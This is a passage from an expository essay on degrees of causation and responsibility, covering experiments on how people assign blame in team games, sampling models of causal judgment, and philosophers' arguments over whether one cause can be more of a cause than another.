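When everyone failed, participants blamed C and D more than A and B, although each of the four would become pivotal only if two other results changed. The number of ways this could happen may explain the difference. A becomes pivotal only if C and D both succeed. C becomes pivotal if D succeeds along with either A or B.

Zultan and colleagues therefore revised the formula. If there are several ways to make someone pivotal, which take n₁, n₂, … nₖ changes, the N in 1/(N + 1) becomes

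N = 1 / (1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + … + 1/nₖ).

There are two ways to make C's result decisive, each requiring two changes, so N is 1 and C's responsibility is 1/2, compared with 1/3 for A. A third experiment tested the formula on 40 people, using a game that the team wins if D succeeds along with either C or both A and B. When everyone failed, the formula gives D 0.6, C 0.5, and A and B 1/3 each. The average ratings out of 20 were 19.25 for D, 15.35 for C, 13.00 for A and 13.35 for B, which matches the order the formula predicts. The ratings add up to about 61, so people were not dividing a fixed 20 points among the players.

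The revised formula also distinguishes among the shareholders, whose original degrees of responsibility were all 1/2. A becomes pivotal if any one of the other three votes no, B if A or C does, C if A or B does, and D only if A does. The new degrees for A, B, C and D are 3/4, 2/3, 2/3 and 1/2, which rank the shareholders in the same order as Braham and van Hees's measure does.

But the formula gives strange results for larger groups. In the election that Mr. B won 11–0, there are 252 ways to choose the five other voters whose switching would make voter 1 pivotal, so N is 5/252 and each vote has a degree of 0.98. That is almost the same as in a 6–5 election, which defeats the measure's original purpose. The revision may describe how people judge a team of four, but that doesn't justify applying it to an electorate.

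### Pivotal afterward, critical beforehand

In the 2013 article, Lagnado and colleagues offer a different explanation of why some team members get more blame than others who were equally close to being pivotal. They suggest that people also consider how *critical* each member seemed before anyone knew the results. Each member of a team of three seems very critical if all three must succeed, but not if one success is enough.

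Forty people online rated how critical player A was in various team games. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with the predictions of a simple rule. The rule gives a player 1 if the team cannot win without that player's success, and otherwise divides 1 equally among the players who can substitute for each other. For example, if a cooking team needs a main dish, a dessert and only one of its two starters, the chefs who make the main dish and the dessert each score 1, and the two who make starters each score 1/2.

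The same people then saw the results of games and rated how responsible A was on a slider from "not at all" to "very much". In one set of games, A was equally critical but varied in how close A was to being pivotal. A's average rating was 48 when two changes would have made A pivotal, 58 when one would have, and 82 and 90 in two games where A was already pivotal. In other games, A's distance from being pivotal stayed the same while the structure varied. When one change would have made A pivotal, the rating was 25 in a game where A was less critical and 66 in one where A was more critical.

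Criticality could even outweigh pivotality. Suppose four players, including A, all fail. If one success would have been enough, each player was pivotal and has a degree of responsibility of 1. If all four had to succeed, each player's degree of responsibility is only 1/4, yet participants held A more responsible in the second game.

A weighted sum of criticality and the degree of responsibility correlated at 0.90 with the average ratings, compared with 0.77 for the degree of responsibility alone. The typical error fell from about 20 points to 11. Part of the improvement could come from fitting the weight to the data, but the degree of responsibility alone cannot explain why people favored the less pivotal player in the games that all four lost.

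The experiment gives weaker support to the idea that people count how many changes would make someone pivotal. Combining criticality with the simple but-for test gave a correlation of 0.89, which is almost as high. In the games that Lagnado and colleagues chose, the but-for test and the degree of responsibility made very similar predictions. But the but-for test cannot explain why players who made no difference got ratings of 48 and 58.

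The simple rule for criticality does not cover a game where two of three players must succeed, but Lagnado and colleagues also suggest a probabilistic version:

criticality = 1 − (chance of winning if the player fails) / (chance of winning if the player succeeds).

If each of the others has an even chance of success, the team wins with probability 1/4 if A fails and 3/4 if A succeeds, so A's criticality is 2/3. It would be 1/4 if one success were enough and 1 if all three were needed. So if criticality affects judgments of responsibility as it did in these experiments, people should judge someone like Able more responsible than one of three people who could each have moved the car alone, other things being equal.

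### Sure that a cause is weak

A middling rating could mean that someone thinks a contributor was a weak cause, or that they are unsure whether it was a cause at all. *Confidence and gradation in causal judgment*, by O'Neill and colleagues (2022), examines both possibilities. In their reanalysis of four earlier studies, most people effectively answered yes or no on a continuous scale, although some answers were in between. In a new experiment, people tended to give more intermediate ratings when they were less confident.

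A second experiment, which Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg describe in *Degrees of Token Causality*, showed that uncertainty was not the whole explanation. It used stories about businesses that dumped waste. In some stories, any one business's waste was enough to cause contamination, while in others it took waste from more than one. As the number of businesses grew, participants rated each one as less of a cause, but their confidence did not fall. Some were completely confident that a business was a weak cause.

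The University of Bern's project criticizes theories of graded causation for a feature that people's ratings apparently also have, so a theory without that feature will describe these judgments less accurately.

### A six and a coin toss

An event's rating also depends on how likely the event was. Hart and Honoré thought people pick out whatever departs from the normal course of events as "the cause". That is why people blame a fire on a short circuit and not on the oxygen in the air, except perhaps in a laboratory that normally keeps oxygen out. Summers argues in *Commonsense Causation in the Law* (2018) that experiments support this principle.

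Suppose someone needs to roll a six and toss heads to win a prize, and does both. Illari and colleagues cite Kominsky and colleagues (2015) as finding that people rate the six, the less likely result, as more of a cause than the heads. But if either result would have been enough and both occur, people give the more likely one the higher rating (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017). Morris and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation*, studied both kinds of game, varying the probability of each event in steps of 0.1.

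Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock explain part of this pattern by ranking contingencies by how normal they are, as Halpern did for Jack's and Jill's abstentions. They grade each cause by the most normal situation that shows the outcome depending on it. When the prize requires both heads and a six, they grade the six by the situation where the person tosses heads but rolls another number, which is quite ordinary. They grade the heads by the situation where the person rolls a six but tosses tails, which is less ordinary, so the six is the better cause.

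This ranking does not explain what happens when either a six or heads is enough to win the prize. The prize is then lost only if both are missing, so each result becomes pivotal only if we remove the other. The two causes therefore get the same grade.

*Sampling models* can explain both findings. In these models, people imagine many alternative situations, and they imagine a situation more often if it is likely or close to what actually happened. *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection* (Quillien and Lucas, 2023) uses a version in which each event keeps its actual value with probability s, and otherwise happens with its usual probability.

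Icard and colleagues combine two scores. *Necessity* is 1 if the outcome would not have happened without the event, and 0 otherwise. *Sufficiency* is the chance that adding the event would produce the outcome in imagined situations where neither occurs. If p is the chance that the event occurs in an imagined situation, its strength is

(1 − p) × necessity + p × sufficiency.

For simplicity, let s be 0, so that p is the usual probability. If winning the prize requires both results, the six is necessary, and rolling a six would win the prize half the time. Its strength is 5/6 × 1 + 1/6 × 1/2, or 0.92. The same calculation for heads gives 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/6, or 0.58. If either result is enough, neither is necessary and each is always sufficient, so the strength of each is its probability.

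Quillien and Lucas instead measure how closely the event and the outcome go together across the imagined situations. In simple games, this is the ordinary correlation between them. The two models rank the die and the coin in the same order.

| Model | Six, both needed | Heads, both needed | Six, either enough | Heads, either enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icard and colleagues | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
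| Quillien and Lucas | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.85 |

The correlation may also explain people's judgments in the team contests without separate scores for criticality and pivotality. The supplement to Quillien and Lucas's article applies their model to both sets of experiments, assuming that each player had an even chance of success. Its predictions rise with either criticality or pivotality when the other stays the same, because the imagined situations resemble the actual one and a pivotal player's result affects the outcome in many of them.

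Normality also affects how sure people are of their causal judgments. *Measuring and Modeling Confidence in Human Causal Judgment* (O'Neill, Henne and colleagues, 2021) reports a study of 3,020 people in which normality affected confidence in ways a sampling model had predicted. *Assessing alternative models of counterfactual reasoning* (2026) tests another sampling model, the Exogenous Sampler, on a realistic situation where causes made their effects more likely but not certain. The Exogenous Sampler did as well as the leading models, and it also specifies the mental steps behind the judgments.

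### Two colored balls out of three

The game with the die and the coin has only two contributors, too few to include someone like Able. *Plural Causes* (Konuk, Quillien and Mascarenhas, 2026) uses a threshold case adapted from one of Quillien and Lucas's experiments. A player, John, draws one ball from each of three urns and wins if at least two are colored. The chance of a colored ball is 5 percent in the low urn, 50 percent in the middle urn and 95 percent in the high urn. John draws three colored balls, so no single draw was necessary or sufficient for his win.

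After ten practice rounds, 356 people rated statements such as "John won because he drew a colored ball from box A" from 1 to 9. They rated the statement about the middle box highest, and their ratings for the other two did not differ significantly. This does not fit either simple rule from the game with the die and the coin, since people favored neither the least likely draw nor the most likely one.

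The next table applies the two sampling models to this game, with s set to 0.73, the value that best fit Quillien and Lucas's own experiments.

| Urn | Chance of a colored ball | Icard and colleagues | Quillien and Lucas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| Middle | 50% | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| High | 95% | 0.89 | 0.19 |

Only Quillien and Lucas's model puts the middle urn first. It gives the high urn a low score because that urn yields a colored ball in almost every imagined situation, whether John wins or loses. The model also puts the low urn above the high one, a difference the ratings did not clearly show. If we treat more likely situations as more normal, Halpern and Hitchcock's ranking would give the low and middle urns the same grade. This is because the most normal way to make either draw pivotal is to remove the other, leaving only the high urn's colored ball alongside it.

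Participants also rated pairs of draws. They generally preferred pairs to single draws, perhaps because a pair gives a fuller account of what happened. The middle and high urns were the highest-rated pair, although the high urn on its own was rated no higher than the low one. People therefore seem to judge a pair as a whole instead of adding up or averaging the ratings of its members. For pairs, the predictions of Quillien and Lucas's model had a correlation of 0.83 with participants' average ratings, and those of Icard and colleagues' model had a correlation of 0.80. Averaging the ratings of the two individual draws gave a correlation of −0.65.

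When a player needs two balls out of three, any pair of draws is both a minimal sufficient set and a cause under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition. A second experiment, with 311 people, used a game in which the two differ. It had two purple urns, A and B, and two orange urns, C and D, and a player won by drawing two purple or two orange balls. If all four draws succeed, the minimal sufficient sets are A with B and C with D. But preventing the win requires removing one purple ball and one orange ball, so the causes under the modified definition are mixed pairs such as A with C. Participants tended to dislike explanations that mixed the colors, even after allowing for how much the outcome depended on those draws. In this game, their preferences were closer to Wright's minimal sufficient sets than to Halpern's mixed pairs.

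People's explanations of losses were harder to predict. A player loses this game by missing at least one purple and at least one orange ball, but participants' ratings fit a model in which losing means missing all four balls. Konuk and colleagues compare this result to the sentence "The boys didn't do their homework", which normally means that none of the boys did. They do not think that people misunderstood the rules. If people think about wins and losses differently, the blame ratings for the four chefs may be a poor guide to how people would credit them for a win.

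In the 2020 US presidential election, states contributed unequal numbers of electoral votes toward a threshold of 270. Joe Biden won 306, so California was the only state whose loss alone would have left him short. According to the supplement, Quillien and Barlev (2022) asked people how far winning each of his states had caused his victory, and generated the models' predictions from simulations in two election forecasts. Unlike the final vote count, the forecasts show how likely Biden was to win each state and which states tended to vote the same way. Konuk and colleagues cite this study among those in which sampling models predicted people's judgments well.

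## A paper with five authors: whether causation comes in degrees

The rating scales in the team contests let people rate one contributor as more of a cause than another, but philosophers disagree about whether such comparisons make sense. Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, argue that they do not, using the writing of their own five-author paper as an example. Suppose author A had the guiding idea, without which the paper might not exist, but did almost no work on it. B put in most of the hours, doing jobs that others could have done just as well, such as chasing references. C wrote most of the words.

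Baron and colleagues think the question of who contributed most to the paper has no sensible answer until someone specifies the kind of contribution, such as ideas, time or text. The co-authors might be most grateful to A and still expect A to do the next round of rewriting because A has done so little so far.

Everyone can agree that A, B and C were all causes of the paper and that they differed in these ways. The disagreement is about whether they could also differ in their *degree of causation*, so that one author was more of a cause than another. It concerns only actual causation, not causation across a whole population, where Baron and colleagues find it plausible that smoking is a stronger cause of heart disease than obesity.

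### The case for degrees

People compare causes all the time. Demirtas (2022), in *Causation comes in degrees*, gives examples from history, law and daily life. A historian might think nationalism was more of a cause of the First World War than militarism. A court might ask which of two factories contributed more to polluting a river. The answers affect what people do, since a government that blames accidents mainly on bad roads has a reason to repair them before retraining drivers. Demirtas argues that these comparisons and the decisions based on them are hard to make sense of if nothing is ever more of a cause than anything else.

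Michael Moore makes a similar claim about law. If causation comes in degrees, Moore writes, the law need only "draw the line for liability somewhere on the scale of causal contribution". He also thinks causal strength usually decreases along a chain of events. In his example, the dryness of a match is 20 percent of the cause of its lighting. The lighting is 40 percent of the cause of someone dropping the match, the drop is 40 percent of the cause of its landing in a beaker, and the landing is 50 percent of the cause of an explosion. Multiplying these figures makes the dryness 1.6 percent of the cause of the explosion. Beebee and Kaiserman point out that Moore gives no method for finding the percentages.

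Demirtas argues that causation can come in degrees even if an event either is or is not a cause. Similarly, a belief either is or is not justified, yet one belief can be more justified than another. The main theories of causation also leave room for degrees. If causes transfer energy to their effects, a very strong person who carries one end of a table alone may contribute more than either of the two people at the other end. If effects depend on their causes, Suzy contributes more than Billy to a harvest of 1,000 apples when she picks 600 and he picks 400. If causes make their effects more likely, a rainstorm contributes more to a car accident than the driver's slightly outdated glasses do.

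These examples show that several theories are compatible with degrees of causation, but the degrees measure three different things. Suzy and Billy spent the same energy in the orchard, so they would rank equally on the measure that favors the strong person with the table.

### Surrounding a tree

Kaiserman (2016), in *Causal Contribution*, takes a middle position on degrees of causation, holding that causing does not come in degrees but contributing to it does. Suppose Alice and Bob join hands around a tree. Neither surrounds it alone, so it makes no sense to say that Alice surrounds it more than Bob does. But if Alice has longer arms, she contributes more to surrounding it. Similarly, on this view, the causes of an event bring it about together, and some contribute more than others.

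Chen (2025), in *Does causation come in degrees?*, notes the possible objection that arms have a length to compare, while many causes have no such quantity. Chen therefore prefers Beebee and Kaiserman's analogy of the novel *Good Omens*, which Terry Pratchett and Neil Gaiman wrote together. Neither authored it more than the other, but one may have contributed more of the ideas or done more of the research.

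Kaiserman's view suits people like Able, who could not move the car alone. But any two of the three people leaning on it were enough, so the view implies that three different pairs each caused the same fall. This is an odd description of a single event, though we can still compare contributions within a pair.

A more serious problem with the authorship analogy is that it gives us no way to decide who contributed more if Pratchett had more of the ideas and Gaiman did more of the research. Helen Beebee helped to develop the analogy, but in their 2025 paper she and her four co-authors reject degrees of contribution as well as degrees of causation.

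### Two assassins

Sartorio (2020), in *More of a Cause?*, argues that causation only appears to come in degrees. Her subject is the ethics of war, where some philosophers argue that civilians are not legitimate targets because they contribute too little to an unjust war. If contributions do not come in degrees, that argument fails.

Her main argument is a puzzle about two ways to measure a contribution, by how close it came to being necessary for the outcome or by how close it came to being sufficient. Two cases from the philosopher Sara Bernstein show how these measures can conflict. In the first, two assassins who do not know about each other shoot a man at the same time, and either bullet alone would have killed him. In the second, the man is unusually hardy, and it takes both bullets to kill him.

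Each bullet was sufficient but unnecessary in the first case, and necessary but insufficient in the second. An assassin therefore contributed more in the first case if we measure contribution by closeness to sufficiency, and more in the second if we measure it by closeness to necessity. The existing measures of contribution also give conflicting results.

| Measure | One bullet is enough | Both bullets are needed |
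|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 1 |
| Kaiserman | 1 | 1/2 |
| Braham and van Hees | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Sartorio has no clear intuition about which assassin contributed more in the sense that matters for moral responsibility. She sees no principled way to choose between the two criteria and concludes that the question makes no sense.

In *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, Sartorio describes a similar conflict between two causes of the same outcome, so comparing only such causes would not avoid the puzzle. A cook makes a dish with black beans as the main ingredient, though any beans would have done, and adds a little cilantro, which no other herb could replace. The beans contributed more to the dish, but the cilantro was more necessary.

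The conflict can arise even between the votes of shareholders B and C, which had the same effect. Suppose that B had a 90 percent chance of voting yes, C had a 10 percent chance, and A and D each had a 50 percent chance. If C votes yes, the motion has a 72.5 percent chance of passing, compared with 52.5 percent if B votes yes. If B votes no, the motion has a 95 percent chance of failing, compared with 55 percent if C votes no. So C's vote came closer to being sufficient, and B's came closer to being necessary.

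### Choosing a criterion, or keeping both

Demirtas replies that conflicting criteria do not show that something is an illusion. Utilitarians and followers of Kant disagree about which actions are right, but hardly anyone concludes that no action is right. Theories of causation itself disagree about overdetermination, because both bullets may transfer energy to the victim even though his death depends on neither.

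The comparison only partly works. A utilitarian thinks Kant's theory is wrong, whereas Sartorio's puzzle arises because both criteria seem to describe something real about a contribution. Anyone who still holds that causation comes in degrees must therefore either choose one criterion or explain how both can be correct.

Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs (2024), in *Graded causation and moral responsibility*, choose closeness to sufficiency because they want a measure that helps assign responsibility. Suppose it takes ten units of chemicals to kill the fish in a river, and one company dumps nine units and another dumps one. Both companies were necessary, so closeness to necessity cannot explain why the first seems more responsible. Closeness to necessity also makes a polluter's contribution shrink when another polluter joins. Closeness to sufficiency avoids both problems. It also implies that the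 assassins contributed more when one bullet was enough.

Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs allow that necessity can still affect responsibility, but only as a yes-or-no matter. They also hold that adding independent contributors does not change how close the others came to being sufficient. That is true of a company that dumps enough to kill the fish by itself, but it is less clear for partial causes. In the case of the seven polluters, five were needed to cause the injury. If one pollutes and each of the other six has an even chance of polluting, the chance of injury is 34 percent. With an eighth potential polluter, it would be 50 percent. We can avoid this by counting units instead, so that each polluter supplied one fifth of what was needed, but then we have to decide which method measures closeness to sufficiency.

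The other option is to keep both criteria and accept that some contributions cannot be compared. According to Illari and colleagues, Joshua Goh defended this approach in a 2023 reply to Sartorio. Beebee and Kaiserman suggest something similar. If both criteria matter morally, there may be no answer to who is more responsible when one person scores higher on necessity and the other on sufficiency.

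Chen, who also defends degrees of causation, describes a difficult case for the view. A soldier shoots civilians in an unjust war, but other soldiers would have shot them anyway. An engineer is the only person who can repair the army's electronic warfare system, but the system does not harm civilians by itself. The soldier came closer to being sufficient for the deaths, and the engineer came closer to being necessary. Most people think the soldier is more liable to a deadly counterattack, but if the two contributions cannot be compared, their size does not explain why. The soldier's intention to kill might explain it, but then the explanation does not rest on degrees of causation, which some philosophers of war had hoped would justify protecting the civilian engineer.

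### More of a cause, or a cause of more?

Baron and colleagues do not think we need degrees of causation to explain degrees of responsibility. They start with another example from Sartorio, in which three people each release ten liters of toxic liquid near a lake. All of X's liquid reaches the water, all of Y's evaporates, and only a drop of Z's gets there. X seems more to blame than Z for the state of the lake. We could say that X was *more of a cause* of the pollution, or that X *caused more* of the pollution. The second explanation refers only to an amount of pollution, so causation does not have to come in degrees.

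This works when an outcome has parts. If one negligent director loses a company $1 million and another loses it $100,000, we can say how much of the loss each one caused. But it does not help with the car at the curbstone, because we cannot pick out a part of the fall that Able caused. The same is true of a death, or of an injury that occurs only when pollution reaches a certain level.

For such cases, Baron and colleagues appeal to other things that come in degrees. If two people beat a man to death, one of them may have hit harder or done more of the planning. If the director who lost only $100,000 was much more reckless than the other, a court can hold that director more responsible for that reason. Similarly, we can say that Harriet pushed the car far less hard than the seven others did without deciding whether she was less of a cause.

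They call their strategy *cutting out the middleman*. Suppose someone claims that X is more responsible than Y because X was more of a cause, and that X was more of a cause because X's action made the outcome more likely. We can skip the middle step and say that X is more responsible because X's action made the outcome more likely. Every account of degrees of causation has to explain them in terms of something else, such as probability, energy or time, which can explain the difference in responsibility directly.

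A critic could use the same strategy against almost any analysis. If causation consists in one event depending on another, for example, we could stop talking about causation and talk only about dependence. Baron and colleagues accept this. They say the strategy shows only that we *can* do without degrees of causation, and they argue separately that we should.

Demirtas would answer that a single notion of degrees explains many practices at once, while the alternatives explain each practice differently. But this is an advantage only if people are measuring the same thing in each case, and Baron and colleagues give an example where they would not be. X leads a group of bullies who would not have joined in without him, Y keeps watch for teachers, and Z does most of the actual bullying. X came closest to being necessary, but hearing that he was therefore "more of a cause" would not help a teacher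 decide whom to punish most, because the teacher needs to know what each of them did.

Kaiserman has suggested that people measure different things when they call one event more of a cause than another, and that one measure is better than another only for a particular purpose. Baron and colleagues ask why all of these quantities should count as degrees of *causation*. If the correct theory says that causes are necessary for their effects, for instance, it is unclear why closeness to sufficiency would be a degree of causation. A defender of Kaiserman's view could reply that one country can be larger than another in area and smaller in population, and that both are measures of size. The dispute is then partly about words, since both sides accept that these quantities exist and are useful for different purposes.

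### Can we combine the measures?

Baron and colleagues argue that there can be no overall score for degree of causation that takes everything into account, as there is for a person's overall health. Such a score would have to rank all the causes of an outcome in a single order, because people need to know who is most responsible overall. The ranking would have to combine several dimensions, such as necessity, sufficiency and effort, and they argue that no acceptable way of combining them always gives a complete and consistent ranking.

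The paper's authors can illustrate the difficulty. Suppose that A, B and C rank as follows.

| Dimension | Most | Middle | Least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | A | B | C |
| Hours | B | C | A |
| Words | C | A | B |

If we rank the authors by who leads on most of the dimensions, A ranks above B on ideas and words, and B ranks above C on ideas and hours. But C ranks above A on hours and words, so the ranking goes in a circle.

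Baron and colleagues rely on a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved about combining voters' preferences. When there are at least three things to rank, no method of turning several rankings into one complete and consistent ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible pattern of rankings.
- If one cause ranks above another on every dimension, it also does so overall.
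- The overall order of two causes depends only on how those two compare, regardless of any third cause.
- No single dimension always decides the result.

All four conditions seem reasonable for degrees of causation, but the theorem applies only to methods that use just the *order* of the causes on each dimension. Closeness to necessity and closeness to sufficiency can both be measured as probabilities, and adding them gives a complete ranking that meets all four conditions. Northcott's measure of explanatory strength is a sum of this kind. With the unequal chances of voting yes, B scores 0.525 + 0.95 = 1.475 and C scores 0.725 + 0.55 = 1.275, so B ranks first.

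The theorem therefore does not prove that an overall ranking is impossible, but the weights are hard to justify. C would come first if we counted sufficiency more than twice as heavily as necessity, and we can't tell from the facts of the meeting whether we should. It would be even harder to say how many hours of checking references are worth one good idea. This supports Baron and colleagues' complaint that choosing a measure is arbitrary, but arbitrariness is a weaker result than the impossibility they claim.

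A complete ranking is also probably unnecessary. Baron and colleagues consider the worry that their argument would abolish degrees of responsibility too. They reply that there are several kinds of responsibility, including legal and moral, and that people do not generally combine them into one. But a defender of degrees can say the same about causal contribution. An incomplete ranking can still be useful, because the dimensions often agree. When the shareholders' votes were coin tosses, A came first and D last on both necessity and sufficiency, so they keep those places however we weight the two dimensions.

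### Choosing among a hundred causes

Illari and colleagues hold that degrees of causation can be useful without being unique. They agree with Sartorio and with Baron and colleagues that they cannot determine degrees of moral responsibility. They are mainly interested in science, where researchers often have too many causes to choose from. For example, a British government project's 2007 map of the influences on obesity contains 108 factors and about 300 links between them. Someone who wants to know why obesity rose in a particular town needs to know which factors mattered most there.

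The same problem arises for one person on one day. Suppose a woman with type 1 diabetes has low blood sugar on Tuesday morning. Her illness, her insulin dose, her breakfast and the previous day's exercise may all have been causes. To prevent another episode, she needs to know how much each contributed. Researchers have developed ways to estimate how far a meal or exercise affected the probability, timing and severity of such an episode. She can choose whichever of these three measures suits her purpose. Illari and colleagues compare this to research on nutrition, where scientists disagree about how to score a diet but agree that a poor diet causes many diseases.

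They also cite evidence that people benefit from hearing only about the most relevant causes. In a 2023 study by Jessecae Marsh and Samantha Kleinberg, who is one of the three authors, people made better decisions when they received only the causal information they needed than when they saw a complex causal model. People who saw the most complex models did no better than those who received no information.

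This is a good argument for measuring causes and telling people about the important ones, but it is less clearly an argument against Baron and colleagues, who could say that the woman with diabetes should think directly about probability, timing and severity. Illari and colleagues argue that people have good practical reasons to keep talking as if causation comes in degrees, and that disagreement about how to measure the degrees is not a reason to stop. They do not claim to settle the metaphysical question of whether it really does.

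### Two readings of the same ratings

Both sides also cite the same psychological research. Some philosophers argue that causation must come in degrees because people give intermediate answers when researchers ask how much one event caused another. Baron and colleagues suspect that these people are only reporting how sure they are that the event was a cause at all. They cite O'Neill and colleagues' first experiment, in which people gave more intermediate ratings when they were less confident.

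Illari and colleagues reply that the research supports both explanations. The second experiment in *Confidence and gradation in causal judgment* supports their reply, because confidence did not explain away the effects of how normal the causes were, how they combined, or how many there were. They also mention a 1997 study by Barbara Spellman in which people knew all the relevant probabilities and what had happened, and so had little to be unsure about, but still gave higher ratings to events that had done more to make the outcome likely.

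Baron and colleagues' reading therefore fits the first experiment but leaves out the second. They can still say that most ratings in the reanalyzed studies amounted to a plain yes or no. The ratings are also harder to interpret because, as Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs observe, researchers typically ask how strongly people agree that "A caused B", not whether A was more of a cause than something else. Even so, the evidence suggests that at least some people think of causes as stronger and weaker. Baron and colleagues could better resist the conclusion that causation comes in degrees by denying that causation must be the way people think it is.
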